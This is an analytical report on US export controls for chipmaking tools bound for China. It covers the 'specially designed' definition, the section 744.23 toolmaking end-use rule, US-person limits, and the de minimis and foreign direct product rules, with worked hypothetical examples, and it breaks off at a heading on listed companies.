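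3. It is the same as a component in some other product that is or was in production, and that product is either unlisted or under anti-terrorism controls only.
4. Its developer knew that it would go into both listed products and products of that less restricted kind.
5. Its developer made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer meant it only for unlisted products, or for those together with products under anti-terrorism controls only.

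The last three conditions depend on what the developer knew during development, which the supplier has to show with documents from that time, such as design papers or marketing plans. The third depends on where the component is used once it is on the market, regardless of its original purpose. A component that a firm developed for a listed machine twenty years ago no longer meets the definition once it is used in an ordinary product that is in production.

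A part can still count as "the same" if its shape is changed only to make it fit. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft. If engineers reshape the pump only to fit a military aircraft, it is still "equivalent", and the release applies. If they also change the fuel flow, it is no longer equivalent.

The releases do not apply where an entry uses "specially designed" to exclude items from control. For example, a note in 3B991 exempts quartz furnace tubes, cassettes and crucibles "specially designed" for the processing equipment in that entry. An item qualifies for the exemption if it meets (a)(1) or (a)(2), because applying the releases would put ordinary items back under control.

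### Classifying a radio-frequency generator

Suppose a firm makes a generator that delivers 3 kilowatts of radio-frequency power at 13.56 megahertz and can pulse its output. Toolmakers build it into etching machines that meet the 3B001 thresholds. Another customer builds the same model into machines that coat window glass. Those machines are in regular production and are not listed in any entry. The firm wants to know whether the generator falls under 3B001.

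An exporter of a 3-kilowatt, 13.56-megahertz generator for an etching machine first has to check whether an entry names the generator itself. The etching paragraph of 3B001 mentions pulsed radio-frequency power sources only as a feature of the machine. Entry 3A230 covers high-speed pulse generators that deliver more than 6 volts into a load under 55 ohms, with a voltage jump that takes less than 500 picoseconds. The generator exceeds the voltage limit, because 3 kilowatts into a standard 50-ohm cable means nearly 400 volts. But its output changes far too slowly for the entry, because a single cycle takes about 74 nanoseconds. This example assumes that no other entry names the generator.

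Paragraph (a)(2) catches the generator because it is an assembly, and therefore a component, for use in the etcher, which is a listed item. There is no earlier ruling, and the generator is not a fastener, but the third release applies because the same model goes into the glass coater. The generator is therefore not "specially designed", so 3B001 does not cover it and it is an EAR99 item. A supplier who expects this result may begin with the releases and skip paragraph (a).

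Changing the facts a little changes the answer:

| Version of the generator | Status |
|---|---|
| Same model in listed etchers and in glass coaters | Released; EAR99 |
| New bracket and connector so that it fits the etcher | Still "equivalent"; EAR99 |
| New pulsing performance for the etcher only | Not equivalent; 3B001 |
| New model developed for etchers and coaters together, with documents to prove it | Released under the fourth condition; EAR99 |
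| Sold only for listed etchers | 3B001 |

The firm would follow the same steps for a vacuum valve, first comparing it with the entries that name valves, such as the one for bellows-sealed valves, and then looking for ordinary uses, such as in vacuum furnaces. A standard gate valve will often qualify for release, but one that the maker has redesigned to switch faster for a new etching machine probably will not, since speed is part of its performance.

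The classification applies to the model, whoever buys it. Once the generator is released because of the glass coater, an identical unit shipped to an etching-tool maker in Shanghai is also EAR99. 3B001 is therefore much less likely to cover a design sold to many industries than a specialist supplier's product, even if both are equally useful to a Chinese toolmaker. A firm that is unsure may ask BIS to classify the item.

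### Where the definitions run in a circle

The etching paragraph makes a machine's status depend on its components, and the heading makes a component's status depend on the machine. A careless reader could reason in a circle, concluding that the valve is controlled because the etcher is listed and that the etcher is listed because it has the valve.

The order of work prevents this. The classifier first measures the complete machine against numerical thresholds, which requires no knowledge of any component's legal status, and then considers the valve. Switching in 200 milliseconds does not by itself bring a valve under 3B001, but the valve is covered if it is for use in a machine with all the listed features and no release applies.

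The releases also limit how far control spreads through shared components. Many components of advanced tools are also used in older ones, and because 3B991 carries only anti-terrorism controls, use in an older tool that is in production can take a component out of 3B001. The newer entries have weakened this limit. An ion implanter optimised for energies under 10 kiloelectronvolts fits the text of 3B991, but 3B994 now covers implanters that run below 5 kiloelectronvolts with a beam current above 5 milliamperes and handle 300-millimetre wafers in volume production. Because 3B994 also carries regional-stability controls, use in such an implanter no longer releases a component. BIS can therefore bring a pump back under 3B001 by reclassifying another machine that uses it, unless the pump is also used in some other ordinary product.

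Equipment attached to a machine can change control status when exported separately. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed chambers that strip oxide from a wafer before the next step, but exempted deposition machines that merely include one. It added that a chamber exported separately needs its own classification. A supplier could thus ship an unlisted deposition machine with the chamber attached, and later need a licence to send the same customer another chamber.

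## The US rule on developing and producing chipmaking tools in China

Under section 744.23 of the EAR, whether an item needs a licence can depend on what the buyer will do with it as well as on its classification. A valve that most Chinese customers can buy without a licence may need one if the customer builds chipmaking tools. Paragraph (a)(4) of the section covers toolmaking and is the main US provision on recursive control. BIS issued it in October 2022 and had rewritten it three times by the end of 2024.

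### The terms that decide a case

The rule requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is for the "development" or "production" of certain tools. The EAR define all three terms.

"Development" and "production" together cover every stage from the first drawing to the finished machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the process ends at "qualification for ultimate use". A Chinese laboratory that tests unfinished tools before their release therefore takes part in development or production, and listed items sent there for that work need a licence.

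The BIS toolmaking rule does not cover "use", the term for running and repairing a finished machine. Two identical parts can therefore have different legal status if one is for repairing a finished machine and the other is for building a new one.

"Knowledge" includes actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer it when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. If a customer advertises etching machines, its supplier can't claim ignorance just because the purchase order says only "industrial use". In response to a commenter, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that getting a certificate from the customer is good practice but not decisive, and warned that an exporter who "self-blinds" to avoid the requirement breaks the law. The test applies to what the exporter knows at the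 time of each shipment, so a firm that learns its customer's real business in June needs a licence for the July delivery, even if the May delivery was lawful.

### Four versions in just over two years

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) introduced section 744.23 along with new controls on certain advanced chipmaking tools. It wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips "indigenously" would be contrary to US security interests. Controls on finished tools alone could not prevent this, because a Chinese toolmaker could still buy ordinary parts that no list entry named. The first version of the toolmaking rule therefore covered every item subject to the EAR, listed or not. An exporter needed a licence if it knew that the item was for developing or producing, in China, any part, component or equipment in six entries: 3B001, 3B002, 3B991, 3B992, 3B090 (a new entry for advanced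 tools) and 3B611 (production equipment for military electronics). BIS added Macau in January 2023 because goods might pass through it to the mainland.

This wording covered a screw for a twenty-year-old type of etching machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that it was "overbroad" and issued a second version in October 2023, effective from 17 November, with three cuts:

- The item now had to be on the control list, which released screws, tubing and other EAR99 goods.
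- The tool being made had to be "front-end" equipment, meaning equipment for the stages between a blank wafer and a finished wafer that still holds its chips.
- Most masks and mask blanks no longer counted as tools for this purpose.

A maker of machines that test finished chips complained that its American suppliers had needed licences to ship parts to China for building these testers, although testing a finished chip does not make it more advanced. BIS agreed that the rule should not cover such back-end equipment and limited it to front-end equipment. It also extended the rule from China and Macau to Macau and every country in Country Group D:5, saying that this would help it see where chipmaking equipment was going.

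The 2023 version was unclear because it covered items "destined to" Macau or a D:5 country, and a valve sold to a factory in Malaysia is not obviously destined to China. In the same document, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a commenter that such a sale could need a licence if the exporter knew that the valve would reach a Chinese toolmaker inside another product. The commenter had pointed out that other EAR rules expressly mention items "incorporated into" something else. BIS replied that it had left out "incorporated" on purpose, to avoid covering replacement parts that go into finished machines. Its reading was defensible, but exporters had to find it in a reply to a comment rather than in the regulation.

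The third version, from April 2024, dealt with this by separating direct exports to China from indirect ones. It appeared in a rule that the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) presents mostly as corrections and clarifications.

BIS finished the repair in the fourth version, which took effect on 2 December 2024. The paragraph on indirect exports now covers an item "either in its original form or as subsequently incorporated into a foreign-made item", almost the same wording as the 2023 reply. The December rule also dropped the front-end limit. Exporters previously had to judge whether a machine belonged to the front end, and could ask BIS for an advisory opinion if they were unsure. Coverage now depends on the machine's list entry. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also appears to undo the relief for testers, because entry 3B992 includes equipment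 for testing finished chips and the remaining exclusion for back-end work in section 744.23 applies only to its paragraph on chip factories.

### The text now in force

The December 2024 wording on toolmaking still appears to be in force two years later. The current text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which includes amendments up to January 2025. BIS was "relatively inactive" for most of the year and a half after that, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In January 2026, it relaxed its review of licences for certain computing chips bound for China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The next large change came in November 2026 with the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*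 (2026), which concerns data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies. Neither its summary nor the list of main changes in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions a change for toolmakers.

Both paragraphs apply only to items that are subject to the EAR and on the control list. Both also apply only if the buyer is making equipment, components, assemblies or accessories in 3B001, 3B002, 3B611, 3B903, 3B991, 3B992, 3B993 or 3B994, apart from some masks, or the related software or technology.

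The paragraph on direct exports applies when the item goes to, or moves within, Macau or a D:5 country for that work. The paragraph on indirect exports applies wherever the item goes, if the firm doing the work has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. Direct exports therefore depend on where the work happens, and indirect exports on who does it:

| Who builds the tool | Where | Licence for listed inputs? |
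|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm | China | Yes, as a direct export |
| Chinese firm | Malaysia | Yes, as an indirect export |
| Dutch firm | China | Yes, as a direct export |
| Dutch firm | Malaysia | No |

The result for a Dutch firm in China is the least certain of the four. In one of its 2023 replies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as covering shipments to an entity "headquartered and located in" a restricted country, which would leave out a Dutch company's own factory in Shanghai. But the regulation contains no such condition for direct exports. When a commenter asked BIS to exempt companies in China with headquarters in the United States or allied countries, BIS pointed to a temporary licence instead, which suggests it thought those companies needed a licence.

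### A valve for a Chinese toolmaker

Suppose an American company sells bellows-sealed valves to a Shanghai firm that builds etching machines. The valves are on the control list under 2A999, which requires a licence only for North Korea. The toolmaking rule still requires one for this sale because it covers everything on the list, whatever the reason for listing it. The rule applies even if the firm builds older types of etching machine, since those fall under 3B991. Because the buyer is Chinese, BIS would review the licence application with a presumption of denial.

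Unlike the valve, the radio-frequency generator from the previous section is EAR99, because the same model goes into machines that coat window glass. This rule therefore does not stop its maker from selling it to the same Shanghai firm, even though pulsed power is one of the features that distinguish an advanced etching machine and a standard valve is not. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 2023 version to cover the parts, components and accessories "of greatest concern", but the control list matches that group only roughly. Officials put some ordinary goods on the list for reasons unrelated to chips, and the definition of "specially designed" excludes some important ones.

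BIS can close such a gap for a particular buyer by adding it to the Entity List, where a licence requirement can extend to EAR99 goods. It added a number of companies on the day the fourth version took effect, and said some of the additions were meant to impair the companies' ability to produce chipmaking equipment. Commenters had asked BIS to name such firms so that exporters would not have to identify them on their own.

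If the American company sells the valve to an assembler in Malaysia, which fits it into a gas-delivery cabinet for the Shanghai firm, the paragraph on indirect exports applies. The valve, as part of the cabinet, is for a tool that a Chinese company produces, and the American seller needs a licence if it knows this when it ships the valve. The cabinet may be outside US jurisdiction, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider that relevant to the valve's licence. Whether the Malaysian firm also needs a US licence to ship the cabinet depends on separate rules about foreign-made goods.

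If the Malaysian company instead builds complete deposition machines of its own design and sells them to a Chinese factory that makes older chips, the American valve needs no licence under the toolmaking rule. This is because a Malaysian company developed and produced the machines, even though they end up in China.

### How far back the duty extends

The duty extends back through any number of steps, as long as the exporter has knowledge of them. This follows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) answer to a commenter who asked about an item two foreign products removed from a restricted chip factory. Although the question concerned chip factories, BIS answered in general terms and referred to its reply on toolmaking.

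A missing licence can also affect later parties in the supply chain. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is not subject to the EAR if its share of controlled US content is small enough. BIS said that a later party could not rely on this rule for an item whose original export broke the law.

Suppose a Chinese optics company polishes mirror assemblies for a scanner project, as in the first section's example. The assemblies are components under 3B001 if they count as "specially designed". A foreign polishing machine that is on the control list needs a licence if the seller knows about the mirrors. Now suppose a Chinese firm builds the polishing machine instead and buys a listed rotary sensor for it. The machine is not a chipmaking tool and is not in any of the entries named in the toolmaking rule. But under the current wording, the sensor's maker also needs a licence if it knows what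 the machine will polish, because the sensor, once incorporated into the machine, is for the production of the mirror.

The regulation is less clear one step further back, where a listed grinding machine shapes the spindle of the polishing machine but is not incorporated into anything. An exporter could argue that the grinder is for producing spindles and that spindles are not covered. BIS's 2023 reply suggests otherwise, because the chain in the commenter's example linked products by their use in making one another, not only by incorporation. A careful exporter that knew the whole chain would therefore ask BIS.

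Few exporters know the whole supply chain. The maker of the grinding machine may sell through a distributor and never hear of the optics company. The same commenter asked about products of which only a small, unknown share will end up in a restricted use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the answer depends on what the exporter knows, and set no percentage. BIS has been stricter about chip factories. A separate paragraph requires a licence for certain Category 3 items when the exporter does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. According to BIS, a distributor that knows some of its products go into chipmaking in China, but can't trace them all, may need a licence for all its shipments. The toolmaking rule does not require a licence by default when the exporter lacks this knowledge.

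The rule's knowledge requirement helps honest suppliers of common goods, who would otherwise need licences for almost everything they sell. It also gives a supplier a reason to avoid learning how its goods will be used. The ban on self-blinding restrains this only if officials can show that the ignorance was deliberate. How suppliers investigate their customers and what agencies can check therefore matter as much as the wording of the rule.

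### Screws, spare parts and masks

EAR99 screws for the Shanghai firm's etching machines need no licence under the present rule, though they did between October 2022 and November 2023. One commenter argued that the first version of the rule never covered them because it mentioned "development" and "production" but not "incorporation". The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the argument because fitting a screw into a machine is assembly, and assembly is production. It removed screws from the rule by narrowing the kinds of item covered but kept the broad meaning of "production", so a listed item is still covered even if it does no more than a screw.

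Screws can still need a licence under the paragraph on chip factories. That paragraph covers any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a restricted plant that makes advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that a replacement part for a finished machine falls outside the toolmaking rule, because the machine has already been developed and produced. Under that rule, a listed valve would need a licence if a Chinese toolmaker ordered it to build an etching machine, but not if a chip factory ordered it to repair an etching machine already in use.

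The seller still has to check the paragraph on chip factories. If the factory makes advanced chips, the valve needs a licence. If the seller can't tell what the factory makes, that paragraph doesn't require a licence for the valve, because the valve's entry is in Category 2 and the licence requirement for unknown factories covers only Category 3. A spare pump that falls under 3B001 would need a licence in that case, and its own list entry may require one for China anyway.

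Whether a company needs a licence also depends on who makes the spare part. The toolmaking rule doesn't require a licence to sell a finished replacement pump for an old etching machine. But a company may need one to sell listed bearings to a Chinese firm that makes such pumps, because the rule covers the production of components as well as whole tools. The bearings help a Chinese supplier learn to make the pump, which BIS wants to prevent.

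Refurbishing is harder to classify. BIS lists it among the activities the rule does not cover, so a Chinese dealer that restores second-hand etching machines to their original condition can buy listed parts for that work. If the dealer redesigns the machines to do something they could not do before, the work starts to look like development, so an exporter would have to judge how much the dealer is changing them.

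The rule's exclusion for masks has narrowed since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then excluded paragraphs .g, .h and .j of 3B001 and one group of items in 3B991, so a listed measuring instrument sent to a Chinese mask shop needed no licence under the rule. BIS's current text excludes only paragraphs .g and .h and part of the 3B991 group. It no longer excludes paragraph .j, which covers blanks for EUV masks, and it does not exclude paragraph .q, which covers finished EUV masks. The same instrument therefore needs a licence if the exporter knows that the customer will use it to produce EUV blanks. Inputs for building a machine that writes masks were never excluded, because that machine is a tool.

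### Parts made in China for foreign toolmakers

Chinese workshops also make parts for American, Japanese and European toolmakers. Suppose a California company hires a workshop in Suzhou to build vacuum assemblies for its deposition machines and sends it listed valves and drawings for the job. The paragraph on direct exports applies because the assemblies are components of listed tools and are made in China, even though they all go back to California.

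The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not meant to stop this trade at once. After October 2022 it gave individual companies authorisation letters valid for a year. Commenters asked for something longer-lasting, and in October 2023 BIS issued a temporary general licence, which lets any company that meets its conditions ship without applying. The general licence was meant to give foreign toolmakers time to find suppliers outside the arms-embargoed countries or obtain their own licences. A commenter had warned that the rule would push companies to move supply chains out of China, and BIS agreed that it might.

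The 2023 version of the licence required the item to be on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only. The Chinese workshop had to be working at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which include allies and other partners such as Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. A majority-owned subsidiary of a Chinese company did not qualify, wherever its own headquarters were. The licence did not cover a Chinese toolmaker's own products or any transaction involving a firm on the Entity List. Both the directing company and the workshop had to keep a record. BIS estimated that only 11 companies would have to keep such records, so the licence served a small group of large toolmakers.

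The licence was originally due to end on 31 December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* shows that by February 2025 BIS had moved the end date for toolmaking parts to 31 December 2026 and added many items in the new entries 3B993 and 3B994. The new wording also named 3B991, 3B992 and their software and technology after the phrase about anti-terrorism controls. If that list is complete, the Suzhou workshop's valves under 2A999 no longer qualified.

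The licence seems to have ended despite the extension. The October 2023 rule had an instruction to delete the whole paragraph containing the licence on 1 January 2026, the day after the licence was first due to expire. BIS later moved the expiry date, but the deletion apparently went ahead. In CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, a copy of the regulations checked on 22 May 2026, the paragraph reads only "[Reserved]", and the amendment history cites the page with the 2023 instruction. Most likely, nobody cancelled the old instruction when BIS extended the licence. The rule of November 2026 did not amend part 736 of the EAR, where the licence had been.

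The copy of the toolmaking rule updated in February 2025 still has a note referring exporters to the temporary licence. A company that followed that note after 1 January 2026 would be relying on a licence paragraph that is no longer in the code. It could argue that BIS plainly intended the licence to last until the end of 2026, but an individual licence would be safer.

### How BIS reviews applications

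Applications for exports to Macau, to D:5 countries or to companies headquartered there face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security told a commenter that this differs from a policy of denial because an applicant can still make a case for approval. Reviewers consider the level of technology, the customers, the exporter's compliance plans and whether a contract already existed.

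BIS presumes approval when the end user has its headquarters in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, unless a company from a restricted country owns a majority of it. In the Suzhou example, the end user could be the workshop, which fits the valves, or the California company, which uses the finished assemblies. If BIS treats the workshop as the end user, the application starts from a presumption of denial, despite the American company's role. BIS may still approve it, since it said in 2023 that it had issued licences to help the supply chains of American and allied companies.

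The Bureau of Industry and Security has become less generous to licence applicants where a foreign product does the same job. Its current text replaces the October 2023 presumption of approval with a case-by-case review. In 2023 the foreign product had to be outside the EAR altogether, whereas now it only has to be outside the licence requirements of section 744.23. The new test is easier to meet, but the applicant gains less from meeting it.

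An exporter can lose a sale because of delay even when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the licence. One supplier feared losing its advantage of faster delivery over foreign competitors. BIS replied that companies can apply before they have a purchase order and that licences generally last four years, so a supplier with a steady customer would face the delay only once. That helps less with new customers. In 2023, BIS considered adding exceptions for repairs and software updates but thought them unnecessary because the toolmaking rule covers neither activity. The current text allows the few licence exceptions that the EAR leave open for chipmaking tools.

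BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a restricted use. If it does so orally, it must confirm the notice in writing within two working days. A company that has received no such notice still has to apply the rule itself.

### The separate limits on US persons

Section 744.23 covers only items subject to the EAR, so it does not apply if an American in Shanghai sells a Chinese toolmaker a Korean valve that falls outside the EAR. Section 744.6 covers some conduct of this kind by regulating "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

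The legal basis is a power to control Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and for foreign military intelligence. This power had generally applied only when people knew that their work contributed to one of these uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made this hard to know. The bureau therefore announced that certain help with advanced chipmaking needs a licence even if the person giving it can't tell what the chips are for.

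A paragraph on chipmaking tools in the October 2023 text covers a narrower range of items than the toolmaking rule. It applies to foreign items outside the EAR that match the descriptions of advanced equipment in 3B001 and 3B002, such as certain etching, deposition and lithography tools, and to the related software and technology. A US person needs a licence to ship such an item to Macau or a D:5 country, to help someone else ship it, or to install or service it there, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The Korean valve matches none of these descriptions, so the American in Shanghai needs no licence under this paragraph. An American who sends a Chinese toolmaker foreign technology for building an advanced etching machine would need one.

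The two rules therefore leave a gap for ordinary foreign parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that section 744.23 does not control foreign items outside the EAR that are used to build tools in China, but that section 744.6 may, depending on the item and its use. It added that foreign companies that take part in this trade, or direct Americans to do so, could be added to the Entity List.

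BIS also excludes Americans from these limits when they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, unless a company from a restricted country owns a majority of their employer. An American engineer at ASML can therefore service a scanner in China without a personal US licence, though the scanner and its parts may need licences. If a freelancer works for both ASML and a Chinese toolmaker, the exclusion covers only the ASML work. The paragraph on tools also does not cover servicing for any employer, unless it takes place at a plant that makes advanced chips.

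Commenters also asked what counts as "facilitating" a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined it as making the shipment easier by helping to bring it about. Invoicing, computer support and legal advice do not count if staff do them only to carry out someone else's decision. A manager who decides to make a restricted shipment needs a licence. BIS also warned that limiting the information that would normally reach American executives can itself be a violation if the purpose is to avoid the licence requirement.

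## When foreign-made tools and parts fall under US law

The toolmaking rule applies only to items that are subject to the EAR. Anything in the United States or of US origin qualifies, but a gas cabinet or etching machine that a foreign company builds abroad may not. The de minimis rule can bring such a machine under the EAR because of the American goods inside it, and the foreign direct product rules can do so because American know-how or machines helped to produce it. BIS changed both for chipmaking tools in December 2024, and a single chip inside the machine is now enough to bring many tools bound for China under the EAR.

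### Counting American content

Under the August 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made machine going to China or most other countries generally stays outside the regulations if controlled US-origin goods make up 25 percent or less of its value. This de minimis threshold is 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

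Exporters count an American component only if it would need a licence to go to the same country on its own. They judge this by the component's list entry and ignore part 744 of the EAR, which contains the toolmaking rule and the Entity List. The component must also be essential to the machine, normally be included with it, and ship with it. American drawings and source code used to design the machine do not count.

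Suppose a Malaysian company sells a deposition machine to a Chinese chip factory for $5 million:

| American goods in the machine | Value | Licence needed for China? | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-handling system | $900,000 | Yes | $900,000 |
| Radio-frequency generators (EAR99) | $600,000 | No | $0 |
| Bellows-sealed valves (2A999) | $200,000 | No | $0 |

American goods make up 34 percent of the machine's value, but controlled American goods make up only 18 percent, so the machine is outside the EAR. If its market price fell to $3.5 million, the controlled share would rise to nearly 26 percent and the machine would be subject to US law. The calculation uses fair market prices, so a special price between two related companies does not change the result. The valves are not included in the controlled share, even though their American maker would need a licence to sell them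 to a Chinese toolmaker.

Before December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already set the threshold at zero for one kind of tool, the immersion scanner now in entry 3B993, when the buyer will use it for certain advanced chips. That provision does not apply if the country that first exported the scanner has put it on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. Companies in those two countries make these scanners, so the provision now matters mainly if one of the governments drops its control.

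### Zero for tools with an American chip

In December 2024 BIS removed the threshold for two much larger groups of tools that contain a US-origin chip. The first is advanced tools in 3B001 and 3B002 bound for Macau or a D:5 country. The second is nearly all other chipmaking equipment on the control list, if the buyer is marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List. By August 2026 the second provision also covered equipment for factories in Macau or a D:5 country that make advanced logic chips or DRAM, the main type of working memory, whether or not BIS had named the factories.

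Both provisions require a chip in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the control list, so an EAR99 chip does not trigger either one. The 25 percent threshold can still apply to the Malaysian machine if the machine is an older type, its buyer makes older chips and the buyer has no Footnote 5 designation.

The new direct product rules apply to foreign tools with chips made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreign tools with US-origin chips to face the same controls. Without the threshold change, a foreign tool with a chip made in Texas could have been easier to sell to China than an identical tool with a chip made in Taiwan.

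### The two direct product rules

In the EAR, a "direct product" is the immediate result of using particular technology or software. A foreign direct product rule can therefore cover an object that contains nothing American and has never been in the United States. An item falls under one of these rules only if it is a covered product and is linked to a covered destination, buyer or use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used rules covering foreign-made goods for advanced chips and supercomputers, among other things. It extended them to chipmaking tools because, it said, Chinese companies kept buying foreign tools that depended on US technology, either to make the tools or to make the chips inside them.

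One of the December 2024 rules covers a short list of advanced tools shipped to any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country. The list includes certain etching, deposition and lithography tools, machines for coating and inspecting EUV mask blanks, and machines for making EUV pellicles.

The Footnote 5 rule covers most other equipment in the Category 3 entries, including the older tools in 3B991 and 3B992. It applies when a marked company is a party to the sale, or when the item will go into a part, component or machine that such a company makes, buys or orders. The rule also covers the "specially designed" components in the headings of those entries. The equipment rule refers to individual paragraphs of 3B001, not its heading, so it seems to leave most separately sold components to the Footnote 5 rule.

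Both rules use the same three product tests, and a foreign item needs to meet only one:

- Someone made the item directly from technology or software that is subject to the EAR and appears in specified list entries for chipmaking equipment.
- The item came from a plant outside the United States, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself a direct product of such technology or software of US origin. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment.
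- The item contains a commodity from a plant of that kind.

The specified entries all cover know-how and software for chipmaking equipment. A chip factory is full of machines made with such know-how, but a workshop that assembles etching tools may have mostly cranes, machine tools and test benches. A test based only on the plant would therefore often cover the chips but miss the etching tool. Under the contents test, the tool can still qualify through a chip that its maker bought from someone else. In the August 2026 regulations, only these two direct product rules have such a test.

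### From US know-how to a Korean etching tool

The contents test connects companies that may never have dealt with each other. In this example, all of them and their products are imaginary:

1. A California company works out how to build a machine that deposits thin metal films. Its drawings fall under one of the specified technology entries.
2. The company builds the machine from those drawings, so the machine is a direct product of US technology. It would still be one if the company built it in Singapore.
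3. A chip factory in Taiwan installs the machine. The factory cannot make its chips without depositing films, so the machine is a major component of the plant.
4. The factory makes a $4 controller chip for a German designer.
5. A South Korean toolmaker puts the chip on the circuit board that operates the gas valves in an etching tool. Korean engineers designed the tool, which matches the etching paragraph of 3B001.
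6. A chip factory in Wuhan orders the tool.

An etching tool that contains a chip from a plant with US-derived equipment and is bound for a D:5 country is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The tool contains no US-origin goods, so a calculation based on their value would have given zero percent. The toolmaker needs a US licence unless an exemption applies, and South Korea would qualify for an exemption for this tool only if it had equivalent controls of its own.

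Machines other than the Taiwanese factory's deposition machine could also produce this result. Under a note to both rules, making a chip includes assembly, testing and packaging. Even if the factory had no US-derived machines, one US-derived tester at a packaging company in another country would therefore be enough.

However, the test is not recursive. Suppose the factory's deposition machine were a Japanese design that owed nothing to US technology but contained a Taiwanese controller chip. The machine could come under the EAR if someone shipped it to China, but it would not be a direct product of US technology, so using it to make chips would not cause those chips to meet the test. Without this limit, almost any factory whose machines contain chips would qualify.

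### Red Flag 26

The Korean toolmaker probably does not know which machines its chip suppliers use. BIS deals with this through its list of "red flags", circumstances that an exporter must look into before making a sale. Most of the red flags that BIS added in December 2024 concern something odd about the customer or the order, but Red Flag 26 concerns the product. If a foreign-made tool fits either rule's equipment list and contains at least one chip, the seller must suspect that it meets the product tests and resolve that suspicion before shipping.

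The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that any chip can be presumed to have involved at least one of certain US tools. It based this on an assessment of supply chain data, which it said showed that these tools are widespread in chip factories, but it gave no figures. The presumption is still plausible, since American companies are among the leaders in several kinds of tool that every chip factory needs.

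A seller could in theory rebut the presumption by tracing every chip in the tool through wafer production, assembly, testing and packaging, and showing that no step used US-derived equipment. But a large tool can contain hundreds of chips from many suppliers, and chipmakers have little reason to disclose their equipment to a customer that buys a few thousand dollars' worth of chips, so the presumption stands for most sellers.

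The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a model certificate for these cases, in which a supplier attests that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or buyers. A certificate can therefore confirm that US law applies, but it is not designed to show that US law does not apply to a tool. In the BIS text of August 2026, the model still had no line for either of the December 2024 rules, although companies may add their own wording.

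### Exporters in allied countries

The reach of both rules depends heavily on where the exporter is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* (supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR) lists the exempt countries, which include Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and most of Europe, with Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands among them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list.

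For the equipment rule, the exporter has to be located in one of these countries and must not have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Footnote 5 rule also takes account of where a company has its headquarters when it ships from somewhere else. The table applies the licence requirements in the December 2024 rule to tools that contain a chip:

| Exporter | Advanced 3B001 deposition tool, any Chinese buyer | 3B993 tool, Footnote 5 buyer | Older 3B991 tool, Footnote 5 buyer |
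|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Dutch company shipping from its plant in Malaysia | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| South Korean company in South Korea | Licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls | No licence |
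| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence | Licence |

South Korea is treated better than Malaysia in the last column because it is in Country Group A:5, though not in the supplement. The Dutch company may still need a Dutch licence in the first two columns, because the US exemption does not affect other countries' laws.

The exemption applies to the exporter and does not pass to later owners of the tool. A Japanese company can ship an older tool from Japan to a marked Chinese factory without a US licence. But a Chinese dealer who already owns the same kind of tool needs a licence to resell it to that factory, because a change of owner inside China counts as a transfer. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory that was always its intended user does not count as a transfer.

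The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for the exemption. The exempt governments belong to multilateral export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and they have the legal authority to control the most important tools themselves. The first reason does not explain the list, since South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but is not exempt. The second fits Japan and the Netherlands better, since they have most of the foreign industry and had already put advanced tools on their own control lists. BIS claimed only that each exempt country could adopt matching controls, not that it had done so. Countries not on the list can get the same treatment for advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls, which puts some pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. A bill in the US Congress would end the exemption for allies that do not match US controls.

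### The companies BIS listed in December 2024

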